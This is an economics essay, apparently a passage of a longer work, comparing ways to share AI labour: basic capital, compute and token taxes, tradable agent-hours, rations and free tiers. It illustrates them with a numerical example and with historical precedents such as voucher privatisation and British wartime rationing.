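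The case for giving people hours is strongest when the government wants to guarantee everyone a minimum number. B spends a tenth of income on AI labour, so B would need an income of $300 a week to choose 30 hours at $1 each. Raising B's income to that level with cash would cost the government $200 a week, while giving B the hours would cost $30. Song shows that providing hours directly is always the cheapest way to guarantee such a minimum. B would still rather have the $30 in cash, so a government that insists on hours must think B's access matters for some reason beyond B's own preferences.

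### Shares in the machines

A government could also give everyone an ownership share in productive capital, with its income, a proposal called universal basic capital. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman argued for taxing companies and land and distributing some of the wealth. He expected companies and land to make up most of the value in an AI economy.

Related plans reached Washington in 2026. In April OpenAI published policy ideas that included a public wealth fund (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). The fund would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). By June senior American officials were exploring whether to take stakes in AI companies and share the proceeds with the public,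 according to *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* (Chen, 2026). In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested that leading AI companies give 5 per cent of their equity to American sovereign funds (cited in Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026).

The sums per person are small so far. Gooya News' *دنیای بدون شغل؟* (2026), which reposts a Euronews article, values a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI at about $42.6 billion. Split among some 340 million Americans, that is a one-off $125 each, or $5 a year at a 4 per cent return. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-off tax of 50 per cent on the shares of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which at the same valuation would raise about $1,250 per American from OpenAI alone. In October Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund, seeded with 5 per cent of its shares if stockholders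 approve. Diamandis (2026), in *You’re Going to Own a Piece of AI*, estimates that this fund and a gift of SpaceX shares to American children together come to about two days of the country's pay. To replace wages, the stakes would have to cover far more of the economy's capital, or that capital would have to become far more valuable.

Growiec and colleagues compare ownership with several taxes for the case of full automation, in which nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital. If a government taxes capital income at the rate τ<sub>K</sub> and pays the proceeds out equally, and no capital belongs to foreigners, then in the limit

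$$\text{variance of relative incomes} = (1-\tau_K)^2 \times \text{variance of relative capital incomes}$$

A 50 per cent tax halves everybody's distance from the average, which cuts the variance to a quarter. In the earlier example, A's income went from $550 above the average to $275 above it.

| Policy | Who owns the machines | Income inequality under full automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal basic capital | Everyone owns part | Lower |
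| Capital or compute tax, paid out as basic income | The same owners as before | Lower |
| Compute and robot permits, paid out as a dividend | The same owners as before | Lower |
| Token tax, paid out as basic income | The same owners as before | Unchanged in the long run |

In theory, a high enough capital tax gives people the same incomes as universal basic capital. Growiec and colleagues suspect that the tax would work less well in practice, because the owners keep the capital and can hide it, move it abroad or use it to lobby for smaller payments. Shares also grow automatically with the capital stock, whereas a legislature has to keep raising a basic income. Trammell and Ho point out that shareholders receive their dividends wherever the company moves. But the government must first acquire the shares, and companies could try to leave before it does. One proposed remedy, mentioned by Growiec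 and colleagues, is to base each company's contribution on its sales in the country.

Token taxes perform worst. At first they might reduce inequality even more than a capital tax, because fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general. But in the model, software's share of income tends to zero, so the share of income that a token tax can raise does too.

That conclusion depends on what a token tax falls on, and the sounder lesson is to tax whichever input stays scarce. Growiec and colleagues treat a token tax as a tax on software, separate from the hardware, but customers who buy tokens today pay for both in one price. If chips became the bottleneck, most of that price would be payment for the use of chips. A tax on token sales would collect part of that payment and so behave more like a compute tax, although companies that run models on their own chips might never sell a token.

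The permits in the table come from a plan by Larsen and colleagues (2026), which Growiec and colleagues describe. Countries would cap the total production of compute and robots, auction permits to build them, let companies trade the permits, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Growiec and colleagues consider this equivalent to a capital tax plus a basic income, but harder to evade because companies pay before they build.

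In the running example, suppose that an hour costs 50 cents to supply and the government caps supply at 120 hours. Companies will pay for each permit whatever they expect to earn per hour above that cost. The price of an hour settles at $1.13, the auction brings in $75 a week, or $18.75 per person, and D gets 24 hours. Without the cap, competition would give D 40 hours but no dividend. The permits therefore make sense only if the cap has some purpose other than giving D more AI labour, such as slowing the build-up of AI.

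### Why the shares could not be for sale

Growiec and colleagues hold that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate their basic capital, because otherwise its effect on inequality "would collapse". They don't derive this. Selling at a fair price doesn't immediately make the seller poorer, but the seller may spend the money and have no capital income afterwards. People who need money quickly may also accept far too little. In both cases, the shares gradually return to people who can afford to wait.

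A ban on sales also has drawbacks. D couldn't sell shares to pay for treatment, and nobody could get out of a badly run company. In 1994 the economist John Roemer suggested a way around the second problem. People would buy shares with coupons that they couldn't exchange for money, so they could switch between companies but not cash out. Growiec and colleagues count his scheme as a forerunner of universal basic capital.

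Equalising one kind of capital can even make access less equal. Song works out each person's share of a scarce good, which could be land or AI capacity, when everyone divides their spending in the same way:

$$u_i = (1-\delta)\mu_i + \delta\epsilon_i$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s share of the scarce good, *μ<sub>i</sub>* is their share of all other purchasing power, *ε<sub>i</sub>* is their share of the scarce asset, and δ is the fraction of spending that goes on the scarce good. Suppose there are two people and δ is one half. If one has 60 per cent of the other purchasing power and 40 per cent of the asset, and the second has the reverse, each gets half of the scarce good. If they instead own equal shares of the asset, the first gets 55 per cent of the good and the second gets 45. A pensioner with chip stocks and almost no other income could therefore lose out. But people with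 high incomes mostly own more capital too, so sharing out capital should still usually narrow the gap.

Trammell and Ho are more interested in control than in income, so they arrange the proposals by how much say people get over the machines. With a basic income, citizens have only their votes. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also votes as a shareholder, and with universal basic capital, citizens can vote as shareholders themselves. Trammell and Ho rank "kill switches" as giving the most control. These would let each citizen shut down some of the machinery, much as workers can now withdraw their labour in a strike.

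The worry is that democracy and the welfare state developed when elites needed workers, and that a state might stop paying people whose work it no longer needs. Trammell and Ho answer that rich countries already support many people whose labour is not highly valued, especially the old. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because most taxpayers expect to be old one day and so have a selfish reason to keep pensions going, whereas few owners of data centres expect to end up owning nothing.

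If people value control, they could also buy shares out of a cash basic income. Trammell and Ho see this as the familiar choice between cash and gifts in kind, with the same exceptions to the case for cash. People may save too little because they grew up supporting themselves by working. Widespread share ownership may also protect others besides the owners, by making it harder for a few rich people to dominate everyone else.

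### From a slice of GPT-7 to a billion tokens

Universal basic compute would give people AI capacity instead of money or shares. On the All-In podcast in May 2024, Altman wondered about a system in which everybody would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research (transcribed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*).

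Altman was more specific in July 2025, in a conversation with the comedian Theo Von on This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025). If the world could generate 20 quintillion tokens a year, he said, 12 quintillion would go to "the normal capitalistic system" and everyone on Earth would get an equal share of the other eight quintillion, to use, sell or pool with others for something like an art project. He put each person's share at a trillion tokens, but eight quintillion divided by eight billion people is one billion. He said that he was making up the numbers and that the idea might be a bad one.

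A billion tokens a year is about 2.7 million a day, 12 times what Litowitz and colleagues estimated American data centres could provide per person in 2028. At GPT-5's working speed, that would cover between 3 and 27 hours of skilled work a day. At OpenAI's prices of July 2026, a billion written tokens cost $1,200 on GPT-5.6 Luna and $12,000 on GPT-5.6 Terra, so a right to a number of tokens is not worth much unless it specifies the model. A right to a fraction of the world's capacity, as in Altman's eight parts out of 20, at least grows as companies build more.

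By 2026 Altman was vaguer about the form. At an OpenAI event in April he mentioned universal basic compute among ideas "with nice branding" that really mean giving a lot of people a lot of compute instead of a monthly stipend (OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026)). He thought this "way better" because people are good at knowing what they need and creative in meeting it, which is also the standard argument for giving cash. His other reason was that people might be shut out.

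According to Knight's summary, Altman told The Atlantic in an interview on 29 April (*Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson*, The Most Interesting Thing in AI, 2026) that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes him as wanting "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", which leaves open whether anyone would hold tradable tokens.

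Weeks objects that compute credits from private companies risk replacing democratic citizenship with dependence on those companies. The objection is strongest if a company such as OpenAI issued shares of its own capacity, because it could also decide which model people used and how quickly it responded. A legal entitlement to AI labour that people could spend with any provider would avoid much of this problem, but the state would have to define an hour of AI labour well enough to enforce the entitlement.

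### Thirty hours each, to use or sell

In the running example, giving all the capacity away equally means 30 hours each. If people can trade, the price settles at $1.25. B sells 19 hours, C sells 16 and D sells 2, and A buys all 37. A ends up with 67 hours, B with 11, C with 14 and D with 28, and the score is 25.2.

A, the richest person, still ends up with more than half the AI labour despite the equal start, but has now paid the others for the extra hours. Before, D bought 20 hours and had $30 left for everything else; now D has 28 hours and $52.50. A is better off too, since A's own 30 hours were also free. The company loses out, because it used to collect $120 a week and now gets nothing. Someone has to pay for the chips, which may be why Altman left 12 of the 20 quintillion tokens in the market and gave away only the other 8, or 40 per cent. Giving away the same share here, 12 hours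 each, raises D from 20 hours only to 23.

| Arrangement | Price | A | B | C | D | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market, no transfer | $1.00 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 23.3 |
| 12 tradable hours each, company sells the rest | $1.09 | 75 | 10 | 12 | 23 | 24.1 |
| 30 tradable hours each | $1.25 | 67 | 11 | 14 | 28 | 25.2 |
| Half of all income pooled and shared | $1.33 | 39 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 27.7 |
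| All income pooled and shared | $1.67 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 28.6 |
| A has bought everyone's entitlement for good | $1.11 | 84 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 22.6 |

Tradable hours do less than sharing half of all income because they are worth less. Each person's thirty hours are worth $37.50 at $1.25 an hour, while the gap between A and D is $750. In a smoothly working market, tradable hours are equivalent to their value in cash, so a tax that took all the company's revenue and paid everyone $37.50 would lead to the same allocation of hours at the same price. Giving each person a quarter of the company would do the same if the agents cost nothing to run.

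Cash and tradable hours have different effects when the price of AI labour changes. In the plain market, D's hours fell from 20 to 7 when A became ill. If D has been receiving $37.50 in cash, they fall from 28 to 10. If D has been receiving 30 hours, the entitlement gains value as the price rises, and D still ends up with 17. Hours therefore insure people against AI labour becoming more expensive. When it becomes cheaper, a fixed number of hours loses value, while a fixed cash payment buys more. The price of any given level of capability has been falling fast.

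What people may sell also matters a great deal. If D sells two hours this week, D has 30 again next Monday, but selling the entitlement itself gives up the hours for every future week. At a yearly interest rate of 5 per cent, $37.50 a week for ever is worth about $39,000, but someone with an urgent medical bill might accept much less. In the last row of the table, A has bought all the entitlements and the others have spent the money. A gets 84 hours and D gets 18. D is worse off than in the original market because everyone now pays A for AI labour, and A spends part of that money on more of it.

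A law could let people sell their AI hours week by week but not permanently. It would also have to cover loans, since borrowing $5,000 against the next ten years of hours comes close to selling them. Trammell and Ho mention the same restriction for basic income and compare it with the American rule that stops people from borrowing against their Social Security.

### Vouchers in Russia and Czechoslovakia

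Governments have given tradable claims on capital to whole populations before. From October 1992, every Russian, including children, could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Holders could sell it, use it to bid for shares in state companies, or hand it to an investment fund. Many sold quickly, when inflation was very high and few people could judge what a factory was worth. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who advised the programme, calculated in *Privatizing Russia* (1995) that voucher prices implied all Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion.

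Cheap sales only partly explain who ended up in control. In most companies, managers and workers could buy a majority of the shares on favourable terms before the public auction, and managers usually ran the companies afterwards because workers seldom voted together. The most famous fortunes, in oil and metals, owe more to the loans-for-shares deals of 1995, which did not involve vouchers. In those deals, banks lent the government money and received stakes in its most valuable companies as security.

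Czechoslovakia designed its scheme to prevent quick sales. In 1992 adults could pay about 1,000 crowns, roughly a week's wage, for a booklet of 1,000 points. They could bid the points for shares but could not sell the points. Officials posted prices in points and adjusted them between rounds according to demand, much as the company in the running example does. The designers had not planned for private investment funds. One fund company, Harvard Capital and Consulting, which had no connection with the university, promised people ten times their money, and others made similar offers. Funds ended up with around 70 per cent of the points in the first wave, and companies belonging to large banks managed several of the biggest funds. Supervision was weak, and some managers moved assets from the companies they controlled into their own, which Czechs called tunnelling.

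The Czech case suggests that the ban Growiec and colleagues want is not enough by itself. People couldn't sell their points, but they still lost control of the capital because they could hand the points to funds to manage and could sell the shares later. A rule for basic capital would have to cover such funds as well as sales.

The precedent is less alarming for weekly AI hours. Each Russian got a single voucher for something nobody could value, and had one chance to decide well. Someone who sells AI hours too cheaply one week can see the new price and do better the next. But the pooling that Altman likes could fail as the Czech funds did, if millions of people hand their hours to a few apps and stop checking what the agents do with them.

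### Britain's study of carbon allowances

The closest precedent for weekly hours is personal carbon trading, which Britain studied but never introduced. Under the scheme, every adult would get an equal, free allowance of carbon credits. Buying petrol, gas or electricity would use up credits. People with credits left over could sell them, and people who ran short would have to buy more. The environment department, Defra, published a preliminary study in 2008.

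It found that the scheme would mostly help the poor. About 71 per cent of low-income households would have credits to spare, while 55 per cent of high-income households would have to buy more. The poor households that would lose out tended to need a lot of energy, for instance to heat a large or badly insulated home. Equal tradable hours have the same weakness in the running example. B, who needs little AI labour, makes $23.75 a week from selling hours, while D, who needs the most and has half B's income, makes $2.50.

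Cost was the main obstacle, because the system needed an account for every adult and a record of every purchase. Defra estimated that it would take between £700 million and £2 billion to set up and £1 billion to £2 billion a year to run, or about £20 to £40 per adult. Defra called the idea ahead of its time and stopped work on it. Much of this infrastructure already exists for AI, because AI companies meter every token. A government would still have to make sure that each person had exactly one account and that providers in other countries honoured that account.

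Charging fuel suppliers and paying everyone an equal dividend from the revenue would have put the same price on carbon with far fewer accounts to run. Similarly, a tax on compute with an equal dividend would give A, B, C and D the same hours as the tradable entitlement, but it would not protect them against a rise in the price of AI labour unless the dividend rose with the price.

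## Equal rations that cannot be sold

Suppose A, B, C and D each still get 30 free agent-hours a week, but the law now forbids them to sell the hours or give them away. A fixed personal amount like this is called a ration. The score is 27.2, compared with 25.2 when people can trade the same hours and 23.3 in the plain market. B and C keep more than twice as many hours as when they can sell, and D keeps 30 instead of 28.

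Yet all four would rather be free to trade. With 30 hours each, A would pay up to $2.96 for one more, and B would sell one for as little as 37 cents, so both gain at any price in between. The ban raises the score only because the score includes the hours B would sell but not the $23.75 a week B would get for them. Anyone who defends the ban therefore has to care about how AI labour is divided, as well as how well off people are.

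To run a ration, a government has to register everyone who qualifies, issue each person's amount, prevent transfers, and have the hours available when people claim them. It also has to decide what people pay. Wartime rations usually gave people only the right to buy. If the four had to pay $1 an hour, A would buy the maximum of 30 hours, B and C would buy 10 each, and D would buy 20, leaving 50 hours unused. Everyone would take the full ration only at 33 cents an hour or less. If an hour costs 50 cents to supply, somebody has to cover the difference.

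A ration also protects people from each other's demand. When A fell ill in the plain market, D's hours dropped from 20 to below 7. With a ration, D keeps 30 hours whatever happens to A, but A gets no extra hours when ill.

### Goods to share more equally than income

The economist James Tobin gave the best-known defence of such rules in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (1970). His idea, which he called specific egalitarianism, is that a society may accept unequal incomes and still want certain goods, such as basic food, medical care or votes, to be divided more equally than income. According to Dimand (2003), in an article that borrows Tobin's title, he wanted cash transfers to reduce poverty without interfering with prices, alongside equal shares of essentials outside the market.

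Which goods qualify is partly a matter of taste. In *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* (1977), Weitzman listed food, shelter, security, legal aid, medical care and education among "natural right goods", and admitted that the line is somewhat arbitrary. AI labour can do much of the work of a lawyer, a doctor or a teacher. If a country thinks D should have as good a doctor as A, and the best diagnoses come to depend on agents, it has the same reason to care about D's agents. Positional uses add another reason. When A sues D, every extra hour of AI labour A buys weakens D's position, so limiting A's hours helps D even if D's own hours stay the same.

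Tobin's argument is hard to apply here because an agent-hour isn't a specific good. D can spend it on a diagnosis and A can spend it on party invitations, but only the diagnosis is essential. A government could guarantee diagnoses and legal help and leave the invitations to the market. A deeper problem is that if AI does most productive work, sharing AI labour equally would come close to sharing earning power equally, and Tobin's argument appeals to people who don't want to go that far. It is a good argument for ensuring that everyone has enough AI labour for certain purposes, but a much weaker one for dividing all of it equally.

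### Spread of needs against spread of incomes

An equal ration gives everyone the same amount of AI labour regardless of need, so even someone who wants it to go where people need it most may not want a ration. Selling it tends to give more to people who need it more, but also to people who are wealthier. Weitzman worked out when each method is better at getting a good to those who need it most.

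In his model people differ in two ways. The number ε is a person's need compared with the average, so it averages zero. The number λ is the value to that person of an extra dollar, which is high for the poor and low for the rich, and averages one. At a price *p* a person buys

$$x = a - b\lambda p + \varepsilon$$

where *a* and *b* are the same for everyone. The ideal amount is what the person would buy if all incomes were equal, which is the average amount plus ε. An equal ration gives everyone the average, so it misses each person's ideal by ε. At the market-clearing price *p\**, the market misses it by *bp\**(λ − 1), because rich people buy too much and poor people too little. Squaring these errors and averaging them over everyone gives

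$$\text{loss from the ration} = V(\varepsilon), \qquad \text{loss from the price} = b^2 p^{*2}\, V(\lambda)$$

where *V* is the variance, a measure of spread. The price serves need better when needs differ widely and incomes differ little, and the ration does better in the reverse case. A higher clearing price also favours the ration, because differences in income then matter more.

If needs and incomes are unrelated, as Weitzman assumes, the variance of what people buy at the clearing price is the sum of the two losses. We can then compare the losses without measuring the value of a dollar. The price does better than equal rations if more than half of the variance in purchases remains among people with the same income.

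In the running example the two poorest people have the greatest needs, so the test doesn't apply exactly, but we can calculate the errors directly. The average squared distance from the best division is 338 for the ration and 1,563 for the market. If the government first pools and shares half of all income, the market's figure falls to 220, below the ration's. The market also does better than the ration on the score once the government pools about 39 per cent of incomes. A country that has narrowed its income gap therefore has less reason to ration.

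It is hard to say which case describes AI labour. Ramp's figures on company spending reflect both need and ability to pay. Usage among OpenAI's researchers is more telling because the company pays, and the heaviest tenth still use more than ten times as much as the median researcher. Some of that may be waste, since the users don't pay, but it suggests that needs for AI labour vary far more than needs for food. But capital is so unevenly spread that incomes could differ enormously too.

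Weitzman's comparison leaves out the money that buyers pay, and he warns that where this money goes "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". He also accepts that letting people sell their rations would make everyone better off in their own judgment, though the good might then reach fewer of those who need it most, as happens with the 30 tradable hours.

### What equal shares cost

Song gives an exact formula for the loss in a slightly different scheme, where everyone gets the same number of points to bid for a scarce good and can't transfer them. The points buy nothing else, so people spend all of them and end up with equal shares, just as under a ration. If β<sub>i</sub> is person *i*'s need weight, θ<sub>i</sub> is that person's share of all need, and there are *N* people, the score falls short of the best possible by

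$$\left(\sum_i \beta_i\right)\sum_i \theta_i \ln(N\theta_i)$$

In the example the need weights add up to 8, so the shares of need are 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Multiplied by four, they become 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 2. The second sum is then a quarter of ln 2, and the whole loss is 2 ln 2, or about 1.4, which is the gap between 28.6 and 27.2. Compared with the best division, A and B have twice the hours, which adds ln 2 each, and D has half, which subtracts 4 ln 2.

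Neither income nor the total supply appears in the formula. Doubling everyone's ration raises the score but leaves the loss from ignoring need at 1.4. Song shows that points would remove the loss if each person's budget were proportional to need. But if only D knows how ill D is, and reporting greater need brings more points, everyone has a reason to exaggerate.

### Flat rations, points and exceptions in Britain

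Britain rationed petrol within three weeks of declaring war in 1939, food from January 1940 and clothes from June 1941. Shipping was the main constraint, because the armed forces needed the cargo space that civilian imports took up. Roodhouse explains in *Rationing returns* that ministers rejected relying on higher taxes as too slow and too hard on the poor. Even Keynes, who wanted to restrain wartime prices mainly through taxes and savings, accepted an "iron ration" of necessities.

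Most food rations were flat, so apart from a few groups everybody could buy the same amount of each item. That annoyed people who wanted more of one thing and less of another. The government issued points for clothes instead. Every garment had a price in points as well as in money, and officials could raise the points price of whatever was running short. Shops passed the points back to wholesalers, and wholesalers to manufacturers, through special accounts at ordinary banks. Brian Reddaway, the economist who devised these accounts, thought points were generally better, but he preferred a flat ration for essentials that might run out, because points are no use once shops have sold out.

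A points system would suit AI labour fairly well. It could charge ten times as many points for GPT-5.6 Terra as for Luna, in line with their prices, and let people choose between them. It could also charge fewer points for slow overnight work than for instant answers.

Few people thought a fair share had to be the same for everyone. *Memorandum submitted to the Environmental Audit Select Committee inquiry* (Roodhouse, 2007) describes how expectant mothers, young children, vegetarians and Jews got extra amounts of certain foods. Country motorists got enough extra petrol for a weekly trip to the shops and another to church, and doctors, vets and clergymen got extra petrol for their work. William Beveridge's fuel scheme of 1942 would have given extra to old and sick people and to everyone in the colder north, but Conservative MPs and mine owners blocked it. Officials kept the list of exceptions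 short to save work, and groups with public sympathy or a noisy lobby had a better chance of getting on it.

Some of the exceptions discouraged false claims, because anyone pretending had to give up food they wanted. Vegetarians gave up their meat and bacon coupons to get more cheese, and diabetics gave up their sugar for more meat and fat. An AI ration could also do a little screening without money, for instance by letting people swap a few instant hours for many slow ones. This wouldn't help D much, since a person with an undiagnosed illness may need many hours and need them quickly.

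### Public support and the black market

Support for rationing in Britain was broad. The Wartime Social Survey, a government polling organisation, carried out forty inquiries into food between February 1942 and October 1943. In one, reproduced in A History of the Ministry of Information, 63 per cent of 2,761 people did not want stricter rationing and 21 per cent did. The report concluded that most people were reasonably satisfied with the fairness of rationing. The answers don't quite support that conclusion, because somebody who hated rationing would also have said no. Better evidence comes from the Survey's inquiry in early 1943, which found that 24.5 per cent of people wanted the government to ration more foods. Opinion was more divided on fuel, with 53.5 per cent in favour of rationing it and 35.3 per cent against, according to A History of the Ministry of Information.

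People still traded coupons illegally. Members of a household could pool their coupons, but it was a crime to sell them, swap them or give them to anyone else. Clothing coupons had the biggest black market. Roodhouse quotes John Basnett, a jazz trumpeter who made a good profit from them for over a year. He bought them in pubs, mostly from women with families, for sixpence or a shilling each and sold them in richer districts for three shillings or more. The sellers didn't think they were depriving anyone, since the coupons were theirs. The police found the law almost impossible to enforce. But large numbers of coupons stayed unused, so the black market never grew as large as it could have.

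Critics at the time wanted to make the trade legal. In 1941 the economist Michał Kalecki proposed that the government buy back unused coupons at a fixed price, so that poor families could get the money without breaking the law. In the running example, if the government offered 50 cents an hour, B would sell back 7 hours and C would sell back 4, for a total of $5.50. If the government then gave those 11 hours to D, the score would rise from 27.2 to 27.9. Unlike free trade, this gives B and C some cash without sending the hours to A. However, the government still has to find out that D is the one who needs them.

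Officials rejected tradable coupons because they feared more fraud and higher prices, and because rationing rested on equal sacrifice. By 1947 some had changed their minds, and the Treasury considered a tradable ration for goods that Britain had to buy with dollars, such as tobacco, petrol and films. One senior official, Otto Clarke, liked the idea that "if you are vicious you pay through the nose for the privilege", while the poor but virtuous collect the money. The departments that ran rationing objected, and the proposal was never adopted.

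Evasion in the United States was easier to count, and some of it was organised crime. In March 1944 the Office of Price Administration, the rationing agency, cut the basic petrol ration to two gallons a week, a reduction of a third in most of the country. Northern Advocate's *Petrol Blackmarket Greatest Racket Yet* (1944) reports that the agency partly blamed a black market that took 2.5 million gallons a day, and that in some communities half of all coupons were counterfeit. The agency was running a publicity campaign against black markets at the time, so it had reason to make the worst places sound typical. National estimates of the illegal share are much lower. Gronek's *Black Markets during World War II* cites the agency's figure that 5 per cent of petrol sales were on fake coupons, and another study's estimate that buyers got 8 per cent of petrol illegally. For meat, the Department of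 Agriculture put the black market's share at 20 per cent.

It also had fewer than 3,000 investigators for two million wholesalers and retailers, about one for every 700 businesses, so the scheme relied mainly on people's willingness to comply. Compliance could be much lower where supply was worse. *Short History of Epidemiology for Noninfectious Diseases in Japan* cites a report that in 1942 people in Japan made 45 to 49 per cent of their purchases of fresh fish, vegetables or dried food at black-market prices.

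### Rationing without a war

Lord Woolton, Britain's food minister, believed rationing succeeded only if people accepted its purpose and thought it fair. Roodhouse adds that people remembered it working in the First World War, trusted the government and expected it to be temporary. Shops also had to honour the rations. He calls public support "wide and shallow", because many people never followed the economic argument. Support stayed high after the war, but people grew impatient with the rations themselves. In a Gallup poll of November 1947, 41 per cent of people called improving rations and food the government's most urgent task (NZPA's *Improved Rations*).

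Lawlor and Wood argue that rationing deserves serious consideration outside wartime, as a way to cut carbon emissions. One encouraging precedent is wartime Britain, where, according to the University of Leeds' *Rationing*, records show that people found compulsory food rationing more acceptable than voluntary changes to their diet. People who cut back voluntarily may suspect that their neighbours aren't doing the same. But wartime Britons could see why goods were short and expected the shortage to end, whereas an AI ration might have to last for generations, while companies kept arguing that they could supply more if the government let them charge for it.

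The bigger difference is how supply responds to price. German submarines limited Britain's imports, and higher prices would not have lifted that limit, but companies can build more data centres. Weitzman notes that Tobin stressed this point: the choice between prices and quotas depends on how far supply can respond. In the running example, a market needs about 64 per cent more hours to match the ration's score. If selling at a price would lead companies to double capacity to 240 hours and a ration would leave it at 120, the market scores 28.8 and the ration 27.2. A government that rations therefore has to pay for new capacity itself, and keep paying when there is no emergency to justify the taxes.

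Food was also close to Weitzman's ideal case for rationing. Nobody eats fifty times as much as anyone else, however rich or hungry, and people who needed more than the ration could fill up on bread and potatoes, which Britain left unrationed throughout the war. Cheap models that run on people's own computers might come to supplement an AI ration in the same way. They would help with ordinary tasks, but much less with D's illness if only the best models can diagnose it.

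Food rationing also mostly divided goods for people to consume at home, while businesses got supplies under separate rules. People and companies use AI labour mainly to produce other things, so a ration for individuals doesn't settle how much a hospital or a car maker should get. If companies can buy all they want, a person can get more AI labour by owning one. If they can't, they will want to use their employees' rations.

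### One ration per person

Any equal ration gives people a reason to register more than once. If A invents one extra person, the government divides the 120 hours into five rations of 24. A then has 48 hours, and the score falls to 26.1. If A invents four people, A has 75 hours, everyone else has 15, and the score is 23.3, no better than in the plain market. People who sell their rations are at least paid for them, but people who lose hours to false registrations get nothing in return. False registrations also threaten public funding schemes that count supporters.

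Wartime rationing relied on identity registers. Roodhouse counts the threat that a national identity scheme poses to civil liberties among the biggest challenges for a modern carbon ration, ahead of running the ration itself. AI makes identity harder to verify because it can produce convincing documents, faces and voices. Proving that an account belongs to a real person with no other account is usually called proof of personhood.

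This is harder than checking a password or a face at login, which only requires comparing the user with one stored record. To show that a newcomer has never registered, a system must compare the newcomer with everyone already in it. Suppose a biometric scan wrongly matches two different people once in a trillion comparisons. If all eight billion people registered, the system would make about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ comparisons and wrongly turn away about 32 million of them. They would need a way to appeal, and a lenient appeals office would also let through people who had already registered.

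World, an identity project that Sam Altman co-founded, scans irises to try to ensure that each person registers only once, and regulators in Spain, Hong Kong and Kenya have at times ordered it to stop. Where a good national register already exists, using it avoids building a new biometric database, but it leaves out people without papers and lets the government decide who qualifies. People can also vouch for each other, which requires no scans but is vulnerable to groups that agree to lie. Existing tax, pension or voting records would probably be good enough to start a ration within one country, but a worldwide ration would need far more.

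Even a perfect register can't stop people from passing their hours on. AI companies generally forbid customers to resell accounts, but people do it anyway, partly because companies don't serve every country and partly because a flat subscription costs a heavy user less than paying by the token. A ration would make such trade more profitable. Basnett sold coupons for three to seven times what he paid. In the running example, A values an extra hour at eight times what B does, and B can transfer an agent-hour by sending a message instead of travelling across town.

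Even if a provider checked who was using an account every time, B could still type in A's request. To detect this and stop B from earning $23.75 a week, the provider would have to read what everyone asks their agents to do, including their questions about medical and legal problems, and guess why they are asking.

### Selling the work instead of the hours

Even if the ban on transfers works perfectly, B could spend 19 hours having agents write software and then sell the software to A, without selling any hours. If every kind of work were as easy to sell, the four people would end up where they do with tradable hours, with 67 hours' worth of work going to A and 11 to B, and the score would return to 25.2.

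A law against selling anything made with AI would stop this, but it would also stop Frazier's taqueria owner from using her hours to run the business, and it would remove one of the few ways to earn a living if wages dwindle. A narrower law could let people sell their own products but forbid them to direct agents on someone else's instructions. That would keep freelancers from using agents on much of their ordinary work, and B could get around it by guessing what A wants and writing it in advance. People could also sell their hours through employment. If B's own skills add little, a company that hires B and asks B to bring the 30 hours to work is paying for the hours, even if it calls the payment a wage.

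The ban would matter most for work that A can't easily buy from someone else, such as help with a private legal dispute that A may not want to show B, or a task that needs a decision from A every few minutes. It would also stop people from signing away their rations for good, since a buyer would have to come back each month for more work. But letting people trade weekly hours while banning permanent sales would give the same protection, without anyone having to ask whom B was working for.

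## A free basic service beside a paid market

Under a ration, A cannot get more than 30 hours at any price. A two-tier rule is less strict. The government reserves part of the capacity, gives everyone an equal share of it for free, and lets the company sell the rest. Many countries already follow this pattern by running public schools and hospitals beside private ones.

Suppose each of the four people gets 15 free agent-hours a week, which they can't sell, and the company sells the other 60. B and C would buy more only if the price fell below 83 cents, so A and D are the only buyers, and the price settles at $1.21.

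| Free hours each | Price of the rest | A | B | C | D | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1.00 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 23.3 |
| 10 | $1.07 | 75.7 | 10.3 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| 15 | $1.21 | 67.5 | 15 | 15 | 22.5 | 24.8 |
| 20 | $1.43 | 58 | 20 | 20 | 22 | 25.4 |
| 30 | none for sale | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 27.2 |

Compared with the plain market, B and C each get five more hours and keep the $10 they used to spend. D gets 2.5 more hours and spends $9 instead of $20. A loses 12.5 hours but spends $16 less, and with the preferences in the example is very slightly better off. The company pays for these gains, as its weekly revenue falls from $120 to $73. If an hour costs 50 cents to supply, $73 still covers the $60 cost of all 120 hours. With 20 free hours each, revenue falls to $57, and somebody else has to cover the $3 shortfall.

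Raising the free tier from 10 hours to 20 surprisingly leaves D with slightly fewer hours in total, because B and C keep hours they would otherwise have left for sale, and the price of D's extra hours rises. But the free tier, like a ration, still protects D if A falls ill as in the earlier example. The price then rises to $4.64 and D stops buying, but D still has 15 hours.

Once companies can build more capacity, it matters how the government obtains the free hours. Suppose a law makes every company give away half of what it supplies. A company must then charge $1 for each hour it sells to recover a cost of 50 cents per hour supplied, so building stops at about 145 hours and the score is 26.3. An ordinary competitive market would have reached 240 hours and a score of 28.8. If the government instead taxes A $30 a week and buys 60 hours at 50 cents each to give away, capacity grows to about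 246 hours, of which D gets 46, and the score is 29.7. At that price everyone wants more than their 15 free hours anyway, so giving each person $7.50 in cash would have the same effect.

### When a free tier beats selling everything

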